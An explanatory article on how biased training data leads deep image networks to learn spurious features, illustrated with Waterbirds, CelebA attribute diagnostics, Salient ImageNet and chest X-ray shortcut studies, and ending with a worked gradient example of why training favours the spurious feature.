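# How biased training data makes the features and explanations of deep networks unreliable

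## What do biased data, unreliable features and unstable explanations mean?

A deep neural network is a computer program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. To build one that recognises birds, an engineer collects photographs, labels each one, and runs a procedure that adjusts the weights until the program's output matches the labels. The result depends heavily on the photographs used. If nearly every gull in the collection is by the sea, the sea predicts "gull" almost as well as the bird's shape does, and the network may learn to respond to the sea. If it does, it will score well on new photographs from the same collection but fail on a gull in a car park.

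Researchers discuss this problem under several names, including dataset bias, spurious correlation, shortcut learning and Clever Hans behaviour. It matters to anyone who wants to use such a network outside the collection it was trained on, and to people who study how networks work internally. If they find a part of the network that becomes active for gulls, they want to know whether it responds to gulls or to water, and whether a second network, trained on a different few thousand photographs, would contain a similar part.

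### How a network acquires features

An image enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per label. The numbers a layer produces for an image are the layer's activations, and together they form its representation of the image.

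A feature is a pattern that this internal activity responds to, such as an edge, a texture, a beak or a stretch of water. The water in the photograph itself is an "input feature". Features do not correspond one-to-one with single units. Zhang and Zhu (2018) point out in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* that in convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, one filter in a late layer usually responds to a mixture of patterns, such as the head and the tail of an animal.

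Nobody writes the features in. Training takes a batch of images, measures how far the outputs are from the labels (the loss), and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Then it repeats this many thousands of times. The usual goal is the lowest average loss over the n training samples:

minimise over w: (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here w stands for the weights, xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its label and ℓ for the loss. This is called empirical risk minimisation. The only data in the formula are images and labels, and no term specifies that "waterbird" refers to the animal rather than the lake behind it. A pattern in the background can therefore lower the average loss just as well as a pattern in the animal.

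### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A core feature is an input feature that is part of what the label means, like the shape of the bird. A spurious feature, like the lake, correlates with the label in the training set but is not part of its meaning. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) adds that the core feature is present in every sample of its class, while the spurious one appears in only a fraction of them. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. The counterpart inside the network is an unreliable feature, a learned feature that represents a label only as long as the accidental correlations in the training set hold.

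Deciding what "belongs to what the label means" requires human judgement, and people have tried to replace that judgement with a formal definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and another part, and calls the other part spurious if it adds information about the label, beyond what the core part provides, during training but not during deployment. This definition fits the bird example badly. If species alone determines the label, a perfect reading of the bird leaves the background nothing to add, even in training, so the lake does not count as spurious. The definition works when the core part is noisy, as it is when the bird is small or half hidden.

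According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. In the existing definitions, a shortcut is, among other things, a feature that networks learn easily. Ease is relative, so whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on which other features the data contains.

A shortcut is not a mistake by the standard used in training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for a regression model, which implies that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on new data of the same kind as the training data. The shortcut hurts performance only when the data change.

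### A worked example: Waterbirds

To study this, it helps to know exactly what the accidental link is. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore built a dataset in which they deliberately linked bird type to background. They cut birds out of photographs from a standard collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". The water backgrounds show oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

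Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The training counts in *ExMap* (2024) match the total of 4,795 and the smallest group of 56 that Sagawa and colleagues report.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
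| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |

The two large groups, where background and label agree, are the majority groups, and the two small ones are the minority groups. A rule that uses only the background, labeling an image "waterbird" if it detects water and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%, and wrong on the other 240. Labeling every image "landbird" would be right on 76.8%.

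An average hides this failure almost completely. A classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right would still score 98.8%. The usual remedy is worst-group accuracy: compute the accuracy in each group separately and report the lowest. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, write the same quantity as an error,

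Err(w) = max over groups g of (share of images in g that w labels wrongly),

and worst-group accuracy is one minus that. The background-only rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

An actual network falls somewhere in between. The 2019 experiments used a ResNet50, a common image network, that had already been trained on a large general photograph collection. After further training on Waterbirds, it fitted every training image, including the 56 of waterbirds on land. On test images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so that there are enough rare combinations to measure, and the average weights each group by its share of the training set. By the same measures, the background-only rule would score 95.0% and 0%, so the network evidently used the bird to some extent. Reliance on a shortcut comes in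 degrees, and the average was only 2.3 points higher for a network that got most of the hard cases right than for a rule that ignores the bird.

The same structure also appears in text. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence contradicts another, words like "never" and "nothing" tend to occur with the label "contradiction" because of how paid writers composed the sentences. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples have a second sentence that contains a negation and is entailed by the first.

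Measuring worst-group accuracy requires knowing the spurious feature beforehand, so that the groups can be defined. Without group labels, it is hard to tell what a network relies on, as *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes. With many classes, a low score in one group may also only mean that the class is hard. For that case, Mulchandani and Kim count how often images of one class that contain another class's spurious feature are misclassified as that other class. The terms "majority" and "minority" can also mislead. In one of Mulchandani and Kim's set-ups, 10% of the men in a set of face photographs wear glasses and none of the women do. Glasses then predict "male", although most of the men do not wear them.

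### What "reliable" can mean

People call a feature reliable in at least three senses, and a feature can pass in one sense while failing in another.

In one sense, a feature is reliable if it still predicts the label when the context changes. In the Waterbirds dataset, a bird-shape feature is reliable in this sense, but a lake feature is not.

A reliable feature also represents what people think it represents. Zhang and Zhu describe a network that scored faces for attributes such as lipstick. When researchers masked the mouth or pasted in a different one, the lipstick score hardly changed. Heat maps of the network's internal patterns highlighted other parts of the face. It would have been a mistake to call that output a "lipstick detector" because of its test accuracy, and further tests of accuracy would not have revealed the mistake as long as made-up eyes and made-up lips kept appearing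 together.

In the remaining sense, a feature is reliable if it reappears when someone retrains the network from another random start or on another sample of data. A feature can reappear and still be wrong, which is easy to overlook. On Waterbirds, a lake feature could well turn up in every retrained network, because the data links water to waterbirds each time. Conversely, one network might recognise waterbirds by the bill and the next by the webbed feet. Neither feature would reappear, although both would still work if the background changed.

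### Tools for looking inside

An attribution is an explanation that scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. For images, these scores are often drawn as a heat map over the image. Some methods compute how much the output would change if each pixel or activation changed slightly, while others hide regions of the image and measure how the output changes. Ideally, the heat map for a Waterbirds image would highlight the bird.

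A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a fixed network to test whether they carry a given piece of information. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In an experiment in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), a probe could recover the core feature even from networks that scored 0% when that feature mattered.

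A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations by combining a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one recognisable pattern, whereas a single unit in the first network often mixes several. People then name the entries by looking at the inputs that activate them most, but those names may still be wrong.

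An explanation is more stable the less it changes when the network is retrained on another sample of data or from another random start. Stability does not guarantee correctness, because a method can give the same wrong explanation after every retraining. An unstable explanation can also be correct. If the first network uses the bill to recognise waterbirds and the second uses the feet, a correct method should produce two different heat maps. But that difference undermines any general claim such as "networks recognise waterbirds by the bill".

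### Diversity, quantity and difficulty

The obvious advice to someone with a biased dataset is to collect more data. Whether that helps depends on what "more" adds.

Quantity is the number of samples, and diversity is how many distinct instances and combinations of factors those samples cover. Adding 10,000 photographs of landbirds in bamboo forest to Waterbirds would triple the size of the training set without adding a new combination of bird and background, and the background-only rule's score would rise from 95.0% to 98.4%. Removing images until each group has 56 would leave 224 images with no link between bird and background, and the same rule would score 50%. But the smaller set would also show far fewer individual birds, so a change can increase one kind of diversity while reducing another.

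Sample difficulty is how hard a particular sample is for the network to fit. Researchers usually measure it by the network's error on that sample early in training. Mulchandani and Kim use the distance ‖p − y‖₂, where p is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the labels and y is a list with a 1 for the true label and 0 elsewhere. With two labels, a network that assigns the true label a probability of 99% has an error of about 0.01, and one that assigns it 10% has an error of about 1.27.

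This number depends on both the sample and the network. A sharp photograph of a gull in front of bamboo is easy for a person, but its error is high in a network that relies on backgrounds. A sparrow half hidden by leaves may have a low error because the network can classify it from the forest. To avoid this problem, Mulchandani and Kim measured difficulty on a clean set of small photographs before adding an artificial spurious feature, a line through the middle of the image.

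### Where the subject comes from

In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten showed his horse, Clever Hans, around Germany, where Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. A commission of thirteen people found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. People unknowingly tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he stopped tapping when they relaxed. Because every public show had included this cue, more shows would not have exposed it. Similarly, a test set drawn from the same biased collection as the training set will not expose a network's reliance on a cue found throughout that collection.

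*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) is the standard early reference on dataset bias in computer vision. They trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve well-known image datasets a picture came from. The best classifier got 39% right, against 8% by chance, even though most of the datasets aimed to sample the visual world broadly and so should have been hard to tell apart. Its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. On pictures cropped to just the cars, a classifier choosing among five datasets still got 61% right, against 20% by chance.

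They then trained car classifiers on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with cars above pictures without, averaged 53.4% when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they did not. The drop ranged from 7% for one dataset to 73% for another. These results reflect the difficulty of each test set as well as bias. Classifiers for "person" trained on ImageNet, for example, did better on the other datasets than on ImageNet because two of the others were very easy. But difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the overall drop.

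Torralba and Efros sorted the causes of dataset bias into four kinds. Selection bias comes from which images are included, and capture bias comes from how photographers frame things (in an image search for mugs, almost every handle pointed right). Label bias arises when people give the same thing different names, such as "grass" and "lawn". Negative set bias comes from the examples a dataset uses for "not a car" or "not a boat". Nearly all boats sit on water, so training does not push a classifier to separate the two unless the training set also contains many rivers and lakes without boats.

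These experiments used hand-designed image descriptors, and for a while it seemed possible that features learned by deep networks would solve the problem. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) tested this in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, using activations from an early convolutional network. The learned features greatly helped with some classes. When a car classifier was trained on one dataset of photographs and tested on another of toys, its average precision rose from 9.7% with the older descriptors to 93.8%. A cow classifier trained and tested on the same two datasets reached 10.4%, compared with 97.7% on test images from the dataset it was trained on. Across forty classes, a classifier trained on the Caltech256 collection recognised 73% of that collection's test images but 20% of those from SUN, a collection of scenes. The older descriptors had given 25% and 9%, so the learned features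 raised both numbers but widened the gap. They also made it easier to tell which dataset an image came from, and neural networks can still do this with the web-scale collections of the 2020s.

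## How do we know that a network with good test scores has learned the wrong features?

A drop in accuracy on images from another dataset, like the one Torralba and Efros measured, does not show which feature is wrong. Often accuracy does not drop at all, because the test images share the bias of the training images. *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias* (Zhang, Wang and Zhu, 2018) therefore looks for the effects of that bias inside the network, without using test images.

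One study examined networks that score many attributes of one picture at once, such as "smiling", "black hair" and "wearing lipstick". People know roughly how such attributes relate. Smiling has nothing to do with black hair, so a network that judges the smile by the mouth and the hair colour by the hair should use different activations for the two. If it uses the same ones, it probably judges at least one attribute by something else, perhaps an eye shape that often appears with both in the training photographs.

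### From one image to a relationship between two attributes

The method starts with a single image and a single attribute. Between layers, these networks apply a simple function called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given image it is fixed which numbers become zero, and the rest of the calculation is then close to a weighted sum. So the score Yᵢ for attribute i can take the form

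Yᵢ = gᵢ · x + βᵢ

Here x is the list of activations in some chosen layer, and gᵢ is the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each activation rose slightly. The constant βᵢ makes the two sides equal. This description is only local, because another image sets different numbers to zero and has different weights.

Most of these weights matter little, so Zhang and colleagues add a mask ρᵢ, a list of zeros and ones that keeps some activations and drops the others. Multiplying mask and gradient entry by entry gives the masked weights vᵢ. They look for the mask that minimises

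average over images of (vᵢ · x + βᵢ − Yᵢ)² + λ × (number of ones in ρᵢ)

The squared term grows when the remaining activations no longer reproduce the score, and the other term grows with the size of the mask. The constant λ sets their relative weight. The mask is the same for all images, even though the gradients differ, so it shows where the network's evidence for the attribute generally comes from.

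For two attributes i and j, the relationship in that image is the cosine between their masked weights:

cosᵢⱼ = (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖)

The cosine between the two attributes' weight vectors is near 1 if the same activations push both scores in the same direction, near −1 if they push them in opposite directions, and near 0 if the attributes depend on different activations. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the layer had only three activations, at the mouth, the hair and the eyes. A network that had learned the right features might have the weights (1, 0, 0.1) for smiling and (0, 1, 0.1) for black hair, which gives a cosine of 0.01. A network that relied on the eyes for both might have (0.4, 0, 0.9) and (0, 0.5, 0.9), which gives 0.80. The two networks could still have the same test score if the eye activation is correlated with both attributes in the test images.

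Every training image that shows at least one of the two attributes contributes one cosine, so each pair of attributes has a distribution of cosines, Q. People then label pairs as positively related, negatively related or unrelated. For each kind of relationship Zhang and colleagues draw up an expected distribution P, a bell curve, and they measure the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

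KL(P‖Q) = ∫ P(c) log [P(c) / Q(c)] dc

where c runs over the possible values of the cosine. The divergence is zero if the distributions agree, and it grows as the network's cosines move away from the expected ones. If both were bell curves of the same width, it would be half the squared distance between their means, counted in standard deviations. An attribute's overall score is the average over all the pairs that people labelled for it.

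The human labels supply only the kind of relationship. The method estimates the mean and width of the expected curve from the network itself, using all the pairs with the same label and assuming that the network has learned most of them well. It therefore detects outliers. If the network had learned most pairs wrong in the same way, the expected curve would shift too, and the method would not flag any pair.

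### Blind spots and failure modes

Write m for a pair's average cosine and μ for the expected one. Among pairs with a high divergence, Zhang and colleagues call a pair a blind spot if

|m| < 0.2 and |m − μ| > 0.2

People expect a relationship here, and the network has hardly any. They look for a failure mode where

|m| > 0.2 and |m − μ| > 0.2

Here the network links two attributes that people consider unrelated, or links them in the wrong direction. Taken literally, the rule also covers pairs that the network links in the right direction but far too strongly.

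We can predict from a failure mode which images will cause errors. If the network wrongly treats two attributes as going together, it should fail on images that have one without the other. Of the two such combinations, Zhang and colleagues take the one with fewer training images. If the network wrongly treats the attributes as opposites, they choose between images with both and images with neither. In Waterbirds terms, this points to a minority group without anyone first guessing the spurious feature.

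### What turned up in faces and scenes

They tested this on two datasets, CelebA and the SUN Attribute database. CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, which they cropped to the face, with 40 attributes each. SUN has about 14,000 pictures of scenes, and they used the 24 attributes with the most balanced labels. The network was AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers. They traced the scores back to the first convolutional layer because its activations form the finest grid. For CelebA they labelled 597 pairs of attributes, 549 of them as "not related", so on faces the method mostly checks whether attributes that should have nothing in common share activations.

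The results for most pairs were close to what people expected, but the exceptions included attributes with good test scores. The network was wrong about "wearing lipstick" on 8.1% of images and about "double chin" on 4.5%, compared with an average of 11.1% over all attributes, yet both were among the four attributes with the most biased representations. The lipstick score described earlier, which hardly changed when researchers masked the mouth, comes from this study. A low error rate can also be misleading when an attribute is rare, because a network that always answers "no" is then nearly always right.

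That does not yet link a high divergence to the data, so Zhang and colleagues biased the data on purpose. They picked ten pairs of attributes at random from each collection. For each pair, they deleted a share τ of the images that showed one attribute without the other. At τ = 1, the two labels agree on every remaining image, so the network can reach a perfect training score without learning to distinguish the attributes. They trained 40 networks on CelebA, using four values of τ, and 30 on SUN, using three.

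As the experimenters put the missing images back, the divergence usually fell, but pairs differed a great deal. A small bias was enough to cause a huge divergence for "heavy makeup" and "pointy nose". It had little effect on "male" and "oval face", apparently because the network easily found proper patterns for both. The damage to the representation was therefore not proportional to the bias in the labels. τ counts only the images that the experimenters deleted, so a training set at τ = 0 would still have whatever accidental links CelebA had to begin with.

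The remaining experiment used test images to check the predicted failure modes. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that doesn't use the network's internals. For each pair of attributes, the baseline selects the rarest of the four label combinations. It then ranks the pairs by the entropy of their label counts, which measures how evenly images are spread over the combinations. For the failure modes listed by each method, they compared the network's accuracy on images with the suspect combination to its accuracy on images that share only one of the two attribute values.

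| Failure modes tested | Accuracy lost, predicted from inside the network | Accuracy lost, predicted from label counts |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, top 5 | 33.59 points | 13.73 points |
| CelebA, top 10 | 25.85 points | 10.37 points |
| CelebA, top 25 | 17.83 points | 8.45 points |
| SUN, top 40 | 29.68 points | 27.47 points |
| SUN, top 50 | 26.87 points | 23.67 points |

For the top five combinations in CelebA, the network's accuracy in predicting the same attributes fell from 73.8% to 40.2%.

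Zhang and colleagues explain why counting labels is not enough to show what a network has learned. Suppose some attribute is common among smiling faces but present in half of the others. The attribute can get into the smile feature if training builds that feature from what smiling faces have in common, but not if training builds it from what unsmiling faces have in common. The label counts are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which happened.

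On SUN, however, the advantage shrinks to two or three points, and counting labels is far less work. One possible reason for the smaller advantage is that a single mask for all images suits cropped faces, where the mouth is always in about the same place, but not scenes, whose layouts vary.

### How much of this survives scrutiny?

The expected relationships are human judgements, and Zhang and colleagues concede that not every bias they find is definitely an error. A network may use rosy cheeks to recognise lipstick, and because both go with makeup, either "related" or "not related" is a defensible label. Neckties and moustaches are indirectly linked because both are more common on men. Someone who does not want the network to judge neckties by moustaches can label the pair "not related", someone who accepts that kind of evidence can label it positive, and someone unsure can leave it out.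 This choice affects whether the network is judged to be biased. A few wrong labels matter less, because an attribute in CelebA has about thirty labelled pairs on average.

The blind spots are the weakest part of the evidence. On CelebA the network had five, and three of them were missing links between "attractive" and earrings, neckties and necklaces. It is hard to see why a network should have those links. Cropping the images to the face may also have removed most of the necktie. On SUN the largest blind spot was a missing negative link between foliage and "man-made", which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the many training images that show both. They would add images that show only one. But if buildings and trees often appear together in the real world too, it may be better for the network not to have that negative link.

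The first layer is useful for diagnosis even though it responds to little more than edges, because the gradient passes back through every later layer and so reflects how the whole network uses each spot in the picture. The first layer gives location, so the method should work best when the wrong feature is in a different part of the image from the right one, as with a lipstick score that depends on the eyes. It is less useful when the two features overlap. Researchers who ask instead where in a network a shortcut becomes readable have got a different answer. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports that earlier work found that noise spread over the whole image shows up in early layers, while a local mark such as a red square shows up in later ones.

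None of this affects the accuracy losses on CelebA, which Zhang and colleagues measured on real test images. Those losses would hold even if half of the relationship labels were debatable. However, they come from a single old network on one collection of faces, so they don't show whether stronger classifiers on broader data have the same problem.

### The same trouble in ImageNet classifiers

The usual version of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection for training image classifiers, has 1,000 classes. These form 499,500 pairs of classes, too many for anyone to label. Researchers had already exposed single shortcuts in other ways. For example, clustering heat maps revealed that a horse classifier relied on a copyright tag. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) wanted a procedure that would work for many classes at once, so they had people judge a network's features one at a time.

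Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on images with small changes designed to cause errors. They chose this kind of network because units in its last hidden layer often respond to patterns that people can recognise. The layer has 2,048 units. For each class, they took the images that the network assigned to the class and calculated each unit's average contribution to the class score by multiplying its average activation by its weight. They kept the five units with the highest contributions.

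Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, then saw the five images that activated a unit most, heat maps showing where the unit was active in each image, and versions of the images altered to activate it more. They judged whether the pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or background. If most chose a separate object or background, the feature counted as spurious.

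The study covered five features for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 in total. The workers judged 160 of them, in 93 classes, to be spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. To check that a feature responds to the same thing beyond its top five images, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images from its class that activated it most and had workers compare those at the top of that ranking with those at the bottom. In 152 of the 160 cases, most workers saw the same pattern in both groups.

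The share of 93 out of 232 is not an estimate for ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi picked the classes with the highest or lowest accuracy. The workers' answers also depended on how a spurious feature was defined. In a trial run, the definition was a feature that could be absent without changing the label, and workers called a dog's limbs spurious because a dog without visible limbs is still a dog.

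So far this shows what the adversarially trained network responds to. To find out whether ordinary classifiers depend on the same patterns, Singla and Feizi added noise to just those parts of the image:

noisy image = x + σ (z ∘ m)

Here x is the image, z is random noise, and m is the heat map scaled to values between 0 and 1, so the noise is strong where the feature is and nearly absent elsewhere. At σ = 0.25, a person can still see what the picture shows. The test adds noise instead of blacking out the region because the networks had never trained on images with blacked-out areas.

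A standard ResNet-50 lost 41.5 points of accuracy on "band aid" when the noise covered the fingers, 46.2 points on "space bar" when it covered the other keys, and 32.3 points on "plate" when it covered the food. The network was already fairly inaccurate on these three classes, with training accuracies between 59% and 81%. The drop on "potter's wheel" is stronger evidence, because the network classified 95.6% of that class's training images correctly and still lost 21.5 points when the noise covered the vase.

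The clearest case is "drake", a male duck, where accuracy on clean images was 95.4%. Adding noise to core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by 0 to 4.6 points. Adding it to either of the two spurious regions, one of them water, lowered accuracy by more than 41 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. Other features that the workers had judged spurious had little effect. Noise on one for "bullet train" lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, which is one image out of 65.

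Noise can do harm in itself, of course, and a bigger region receives more of it. Singla and Feizi repeated the comparison with equal amounts of noise on core and spurious regions and saw similar trends. The heat maps are also blurry, so some noise meant for the background lands on the object. That might account for a few points but hardly for the drake. It is harder to know what to make of the overall averages. Across four standard networks, noise on core regions and noise on spurious regions cost about the same, which Singla and Feizi take to mean that the networks do not distinguish between them. But the two averages come from different sets of images, and a small loss from noise on a duck's head may only mean that the head remained recognisable. (*Spuriosity Rankings*, a later work, sorts the images of each class by how strongly they show such features.)

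Standard accuracy did not reveal these differences. The network had 100% accuracy on both "triumphal arch" and "ostrich", yet with very strong noise (σ = 2) on the spurious regions, it recognised about 40% of the arches but almost none of the ostriches.

### Chest X-rays that give away the hospital

The duck without water is a harmless example, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found the same kind of problem in medicine in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from Indiana for testing. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% in the NIH data and 1.0% in the Indiana data.

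The AUC measures performance as the probability that the network ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Since it did better on the mixture than on either part, much of the 0.931 must have come from ranking patients of one hospital above patients of the other. Ranking patients only by hospital, without using the X-rays, would have scored 0.861.

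Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right, but there were many others. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

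To find out whether a pneumonia network exploits such clues, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how strongly hospital and disease were linked. Each set had 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both sources, the network scored 0.739 on the usual test, which uses new patients from the same sources, and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the usual test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

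Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise. The decline there from 0.732 to 0.641 could be partly chance, because the confidence intervals overlap, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too wide to be explained by chance. Networks trained on data from only one of the two hospitals did not perform significantly worse in Indiana, which fits the idea that mixing sources with different disease rates created the shortcut.

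Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built training sets in which all images of infected patients came from one source and all images of uninfected patients came from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a set using 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites, with the NIH collection as negatives. Their networks did well on held-out images of the same kind but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

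To see what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, leaving the lungs unchanged. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 in the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million in the negative one. A thousand swaps of random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. This test used one pair of images. The networks also used information from the lungs, since the heat maps sometimes highlighted them.

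Cropping the images to the lungs does not remove the problem either. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a related study of COVID-19 X-rays, found that networks could still exploit differences between image sources after such a crop. Testing at another hospital can also miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from hospitals they had not trained on. If either is correlated with infection at both the training and test hospitals, a network can keep its score by using that shortcut.

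Newer networks have related problems. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to X-rays of patients without any findings. They tested publicly available models on these images, and in every model, adding one disease also changed the predictions for others. In Ark+, a recent general-purpose model for chest X-rays, an added lung mass raised the predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. Yet Ark+ had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 for the study's six diseases on the Spanish PadChest collection.

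Some of that reaction is legitimate. Radiologists who checked the edited images saw an enlarged heart in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs and, for most other diseases, in 35% to 50%. A model that reports an enlarged heart where the radiologists saw one is right, but the enlarged hearts do not explain why adding fluid should change the prediction for a hernia.

### A cue can be inside the network without driving its answers

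The networks' answers changed when Zech and colleagues changed the training data and when DeGrave and colleagues changed the image. Finding a suspicious feature inside a network is weaker evidence, as is a successful probe, because the network may not rely on that information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, reports an experiment on UNI, a general-purpose network for microscope images of tissue. A correction to the network's features lowered the AUC for recognising the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, but lowered the AUC for disease only from 0.982 to 0.961. The features had therefore contained a lot of information about the hospital that the diagnosis hardly needed.

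A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and components called attention heads control how much each patch contributes to the next layer. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found that one of the 144 heads in such a network focused on the top left corner, where hospitals often print text, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted over the corner with something that looked like tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half in those 123 images and stayed about the same in the other 77.

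They then switched the head off in a version of the network trained to diagnose X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the corner and in 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads as well raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text in many places, so removing three heads is not enough. They may be right, but the figures are equally consistent with a diagnosis that does not depend on the text. They had also first found the head in a network trained only on ordinary photographs, so it did not learn to respond to high-contrast corners from a link between hospital text and disease.

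## Why does training prefer the unreliable feature when a reliable one is available?

In the Waterbirds training set, the bird predicts the right label for every image, while the background predicts it for only 95% of them. A search for the best single predictor would choose the bird, but gradient descent changes the weights at each step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A feature that quickly starts to lower the loss therefore has an advantage over one that would eventually lower it further.

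The usual explanation is that the network first learns the feature that is easier to extract, and a stretch of water is often easier than the shape of a bird. The loss on the majority samples then falls, because the water is enough to classify them correctly. With a low loss, these samples contribute little to the gradient, which leaves only a weak signal for learning the bird's shape.

### A worked example with 95% agreement

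Suppose every label y is +1 or −1. A core feature c always equals y, and a spurious feature s equals y in 95% of the samples. The network's score is

f = a·s + b·c

where training adjusts a and b, starting from zero. The margin of a sample is m = y·f. It is positive if the network is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^−m), and a small increase in the margin lowers it at the rate

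1 / (1 + e^m)

A sample's influence on the weights is 0.5 when its margin is zero, close to 0 when the network gets it right with confidence, and close to 1 when the network gets it confidently wrong.

At the start every margin is zero, so every sample pulls with strength 0.5. The core feature agrees with all the labels, so the average pull towards it is 0.5. The spurious feature agrees with only 95% of them, so the average pull towards it is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45. If both features were equally easy to extract, the network would therefore learn the core feature faster from the first step. The explanation only works if something else makes the network learn the spurious feature faster early on.

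Training can prefer the unreliable feature simply because it covers more of the image. Suppose a simple model has one weight per pixel, and an image has 40,000 pixels of water and 4,000 pixels of bird. Each gradient step adjusts ten times as many weights for the water as for the bird, and their effects add up, so the water's contribution to the score grows about ten times as fast.

Now suppose that the network has learned only the spurious feature, so b is still zero. Majority samples have a margin of a and minority samples a margin of −a. The pull on a is

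0.95 / (1 + e^a) − 0.05 / (1 + e^−a)

and it reaches zero when e^a = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, which means a ≈ 2.9. At that point each majority sample pulls with strength 1/20 and each minority sample with strength 19/20. All of them still pull towards the core feature, with a total of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. That is about a fifth of the pull at the start. For a minority share λ, the same calculation gives 2λ(1 − λ).

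| Samples that agree with the spurious feature | Margin at which its weight settles | Remaining pull towards the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.375 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.095 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.020 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.002 |

Half of the remaining pull comes from the minority samples, however few they are.

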